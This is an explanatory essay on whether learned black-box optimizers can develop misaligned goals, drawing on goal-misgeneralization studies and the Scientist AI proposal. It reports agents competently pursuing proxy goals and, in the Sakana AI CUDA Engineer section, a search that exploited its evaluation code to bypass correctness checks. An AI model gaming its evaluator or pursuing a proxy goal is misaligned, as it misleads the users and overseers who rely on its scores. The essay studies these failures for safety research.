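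To tell whether an optimizer ignores scores because it can't use them or because it has a competing goal, an experimenter first has to show that it can use them when no such goal would interfere. She could test a learned numerical optimizer on functions whose good points lie in regions it doesn't habitually favour or avoid. If it follows the scores there, but stays in the region it favours when better scores are available elsewhere, inability to use the scores is no longer a good explanation. If it fails on both kinds of function, it may be searching by habit alone.

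## When would a search bias amount to a misaligned goal, and what would follow?

An optimizer that can follow the scores but still stays in the region it favours may have a goal of its own, or only an inefficient habit. Reinforcement learning researchers have a criterion for answering the same question about the agents they train. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

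In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they put it in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

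An agent that got stuck would have shown a failure of capability instead. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. One treats the agent as a goal-seeker and averages the path's probability over many possible rewards, while the other treats it as a "device" that follows some fixed rule. For a policy in a small grid that walked to where the goal had been in training, the negative logarithm of the path's probability was 14.1 under the goal-seeker explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means more probable). For a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere, the figures were 72 and 69, so the device explanation fit slightly better. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with prior probabilities and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

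*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a criterion that is easier to apply. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training or prompting would get it to do the task well. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal and not the intended one. The system need not represent that other goal internally, so a recurrent optimizer could meet this criterion even if it runs no internal search and is therefore not an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

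One of Shah and colleagues' examples closely resembles a learned black-box optimizer. An agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It receives its past rewards as input, so it can work out the order by trial and error. In training, it often had a partner that already knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. Shah and colleagues then paired it with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following its partner and accumulated penalties, even though it received each one as input. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

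The correct order here arrives at test time, much as the function does in black-box optimization. So a network can pursue something else even when its intended target comes from outside. But this agent also had a partner to follow, whereas most black-box optimizers have only the scores. A language model with a written task description is more like the agent, because it can follow the description as the agent could follow its partner.

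### A test for an optimizer

A fixed bias towards the centre of the search region does not meet Shah and colleagues' criterion, which requires a non-trivial task on which the system does nearly as well as possible. Querying the centre is trivial because an optimizer can do it in one step, whereas the CoinRun agent needed skill to reach the end of the level.

A better test would use a feature that the optimizer has to find. MetaBO's toy functions could provide one, since the network learned to work out the position of the peak, h, from the score at the bump near 0.2. Suppose an experimenter turned the peak into a dip:

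f(x) = h exp(−(x − 0.2)² / 0.02) − 2 exp(−(x − h)² / 0.0002) − 1

The score at h is now about −3, and the best available score is h − 1, at the top of the bump. The optimizer's second query would probably still be at h, since every training function had its peak there. That would be a reasonable mistake, so the later queries matter more. An optimizer that follows the scores would return to the bump. One that had learned to pursue the place indicated by the bump would keep querying around h, at 0.65 on one function and at 0.85 on another, while its scores stayed low. It would use the first score skilfully to locate h but disregard the later scores as a measure of quality.

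The dip is unlike anything in MetaBO's training, so the network might also stay there because it lacks the ability to return to the bump. The experimenter could check this by briefly training a copy on a few inverted functions. If the copy learned to return much faster than a new network would, the original already had most of that ability.

Another test is to change the number of queries. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. Monsters were almost always present in the 25-step training episodes, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after most of the monsters were gone, and it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. An optimizer trained on short searches might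 similarly keep gathering information in a long search after that information no longer helps it find a better point.

### What would a habit do that a goal would not?

The two readings make different predictions about what happens when someone interferes with the search.

| Change | If the bias is a habit | If the bias is a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Move the favoured feature | Queries stay where they were | Queries follow the feature |
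| Block the usual queries | The search goes wherever the scores lead | The search finds other points with the feature |
| Force a query elsewhere that scores very well | The search often moves there | The search returns to the feature |
| Train on more varied functions | The bias fades | The bias may fade too |

Suppose a chemist's optimizer receives the prices of compounds and favours cheap ones, and the supplier then discontinues the 20 cheapest. If the optimizer was pursuing cheapness, it will move to the next cheapest compounds, but if it only had a habit of querying those 20, the bias will disappear. The move to the next cheapest is likely to be found in optimizers with a learned acquisition function. If that function's rating included a bonus for cheapness, the hand-written inner search would pick the best remaining cheap compound without further learning.

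Optimizer Q from the earlier example, with its fixed bonus of 0.068 for region A, gives a mixed result. Suppose the program forces Q to query a point in region B, where any two points have a correlation of 0.9, and that point scores 0.9. Q now predicts a score of 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.86 at other points in B, with a standard deviation of 0.044. The expected improvement there is only about 0.004, because the score to beat is now 0.9. Q therefore returns to A, where it predicts a score of 0.23. But if the program blocks A, Q searches B normally and doesn't look for a substitute. Q has a preference, but reaching A takes no skill, and Q has no way of pursuing anything like A elsewhere.

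More varied training would help under either reading, so its success would not show which one was right. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. In a similar experiment, an agent that had to find cheese in a maze kept using location as a guide unless the cheese could appear in quite a large region during training. Shah and colleagues add that it is hard to anticipate every kind of variety that will matter later.

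Improving the forecasts is a more revealing remedy, because whether it works depends on the cause of the bias. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent with a biased reward model may do more harm if its model of the world improves, because it then plans more competently for the wrong goal. A more accurate surrogate would help an optimizer that stays in a region because of a mistaken forecast, but not Q, which already forecasts a lower score in A than in B.

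The published evidence on learned black-box optimizers is consistent with habits, mistaken expectations and inability. Some optimizers start every search at the same point, some do badly on unfamiliar functions, and some language models do no better with true scores than with shuffled ones. No published experiment seems to show a learned black-box optimizer skilfully tracking a proxy while its scores get worse, but few people have looked for this. Reinforcement-learning agents have tracked proxies in this way, so trained networks can do it. However, Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce the effect, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

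The distinction affects how much damage to expect. Langosco and colleagues argue that incompetence can only cause accidents, whereas an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states. Black-box optimizers usually return the best point they queried, which limits the damage. Even if an optimizer uses 99 of its 100 queries to pursue a proxy, the user still gets the best of the 100 points. This protection requires that the scores be right and the queries themselves be harmless.

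### What if the oracle measures the wrong thing?

An optimizer with no preferences of its own can still produce bad results if the score it follows is faulty. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster programs for Nvidia's chips. The company reported that some common operations ran 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users found that some of the programs were not faster. Sakana AI acknowledged that the search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let programs avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

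A goal in the weights isn't needed to explain this case, because the search was for programs with high scores and it found some. It also mattered that the candidates were programs. A program that runs alongside its own test can sometimes interfere with the code that scores it, while a learning rate is only a number and cannot.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the general pattern, known as Goodhart's law. Optimizing an approximate measure of what people care about improves the real result at first. Beyond some point, further optimization makes the real result worse while the measure keeps rising. A better optimizer reaches that point sooner. Offline optimization has the same weakness, but the search exploits errors in a trained model.

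The scores help to show whether the fault lies in the oracle or the optimizer. Langosco and colleagues note that a badly specified reward leads to unwanted behaviour that scores well, whereas goal misgeneralization leads to low scores. A user who gets a useless design with an excellent score should therefore examine the oracle first. If the design also scored badly, and there was good reason to search elsewhere, she should examine the optimizer.

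A search bias can protect against a faulty oracle. An optimizer that strongly favours conventional designs is less likely to find a strange design that the oracle wrongly scores highly, but also less likely to find one that really is better. The optimizer cannot distinguish the two by their scores.

### When a query is itself an outcome

A query to a simulator normally only returns a score and uses computing time. A query to a laboratory uses materials and may put someone at risk. It also determines which facts people learn. If an optimizer uses 95 of 100 experiments to test compounds for one disease, doctors end up knowing more about that disease, whatever the best score was. In such cases, a search bias affects the world directly, even if the optimizer eventually returns the best compound.

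*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls an agent goal-directed if it favours some outcomes in the world over others that are otherwise on a par. By this definition, whether a learned optimizer has a goal can depend on what it is connected to. A tendency to query the left before the right makes no difference to the world when the oracle is a simulator, but the same weights favour one outcome over another if left and right stand for two groups of patients. The definition also counts a classifier as having a preference if someone artificially gives one class twice the weight of another. The optimizer that gives left peaks three times the weight would have a preference for the same reason, though an observer could not tell it from one that merely assigns them a higher probability.

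Queries can also change the function. In a typical selection process, according to *Selection vs Control*, the quality of an option does not depend on earlier choices. Real oracles can violate this condition. Suppose an optimizer tunes a website's settings and the score is the average rating from its users. Of 100 users, 50 give a rating of 8 and 50 give a rating of 2, for an average of 5. If the optimizer tries a setting so irritating that 25 of the unhappy users leave, nobody is happier, but the average rises to (50 × 8 + 25 × 2) / 75 = 6.

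An optimizer trained on fixed functions would not have learned to drive users away on purpose, but it might still treat the irritating setting as good. If meta-training used oracles that react in this way and rewarded the total score, the training could teach the network to raise later scores by making queries that change who provides them, instead of by finding a better point.

### Can a predictor without goals choose the experiments?

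Scientist AI, a design proposed by a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is meant to understand the world without having goals in it. A neural network estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a body of data, and has no preference about what people do with the answer. But science also requires experiments, and a person or a system has to choose them.

The 2025 paper proposes a separate network for this, the experiment generator. It favours experiments with a high expected information gain about competing theories:

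gain(x) = H(outcome of x) − E[H(outcome of x, given the theory)]

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and E is the average over the theories, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose two theories are equally likely. In one experiment, the first theory gives success a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1, so the gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. In another, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so the gain is only 0.029 bits.

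To train the generator efficiently, the designers would first train another network to estimate these gains. An exploratory version of the current generator would propose an experiment, and the system would draw a theory relevant to it and then an outcome that the theory would predict. The probabilities of many such outcomes would provide the training data for the estimating network. The generator itself would be a GFlowNet, a type of network that learns to sample options in proportion to a reward instead of always choosing the best one. In the example, it would choose the first experiment about 95 percent of the time and the second about 5 percent. Humans would then run the chosen experiments and add the results to the data for the next round.

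Sampling in proportion to the gain should prevent some of the neglect that a strict maximum would cause, since every informative experiment has some chance of being chosen. However, a trained generator only approximates these proportions. The paper warns that such networks can miss whole regions of good options they never encountered in training, and a generator that rarely proposes some kind of experiment gets little training on it. The formula can also neglect experiments when the list of theories is incomplete. If both theories predict the same result for a third experiment, its gain is zero, even if a theory nobody has thought of predicts a different result. The paper's partial remedy is to include every theory human scientists have already proposed.

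The other safeguards mainly address harm and manipulation. Scientist AI would estimate the risk of each proposed experiment and reject those above a threshold. This can stop a dangerous query, but it does not add queries that were neglected. If 95 percent of the proposals concern region A and all the proposals are safe, the check approves them all and region A's share stays at 95 percent.

The paper also considers a system that tampers with its sources of information, and suggests excluding this from the experiment's scope. For ordinary predictions, it proposes asking what would happen if the system's answer had no influence on the world. That question is less useful for choosing experiments, because a proposed experiment has no value unless someone carries it out.

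Later work further separates the predictor from the choice of queries. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that neither performs experiments nor desires new understanding. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages their predictions and does not look for a test to decide between them. This avoids a learned drive to investigate, but a system that does not try to reduce its uncertainty cannot do the work of a black-box optimizer. A person or another program has to choose the queries, and the question of bias then applies to that chooser.

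Fornasiere and colleagues include a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments for a neutral estimator to evaluate. They hold the generator to a lower standard of neutrality because the estimator can reject misleading arguments. This reasoning does not carry over well to experiments. The estimator can reject a bad proposal, but it cannot correct a one-sided selection of individually harmless experiments unless someone queries it about the missing ones.

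*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The argument relies on consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of using a prediction never serve as a reward. It covers only the predictor and measures safety against what the available data can support, so it excludes harm from honest mistakes due to missing data. A biased choice of experiments would produce this kind of gap in the data. The predictor could be honest about its uncertainty in region B and remain uncertain because nobody ran an experiment there.

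The experimental cycle is also hard to reconcile with their training rules, which require a fixed dataset and forbid using the model's own deployed outputs to generate its training signal. If the model helps choose experiments and then trains on the results, its outputs influence its later training. One could treat each round's data as a new fixed dataset, so that no round rewards a prediction for its consequences. But the predictor would still inherit any skew that the earlier choices of experiments had introduced into the data.

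Bengio and colleagues want to put any agency the system needs in explicit code that people can audit. For experiments, this could mean using a written formula to calculate information gain from the predictor's probabilities, instead of training a network to choose. An engineer could then read the rule, much as a user of πBO can read her own prior. The engineer would still need to check where the candidates come from, since a neutral formula can only select from the experiments it is given. *AI Safety* (2026) places Scientist AI within a wider system of independent verification and operational controls. That wider system could check the choice of queries by recording which experiments Scientist AI proposes and regularly running some that it does not.
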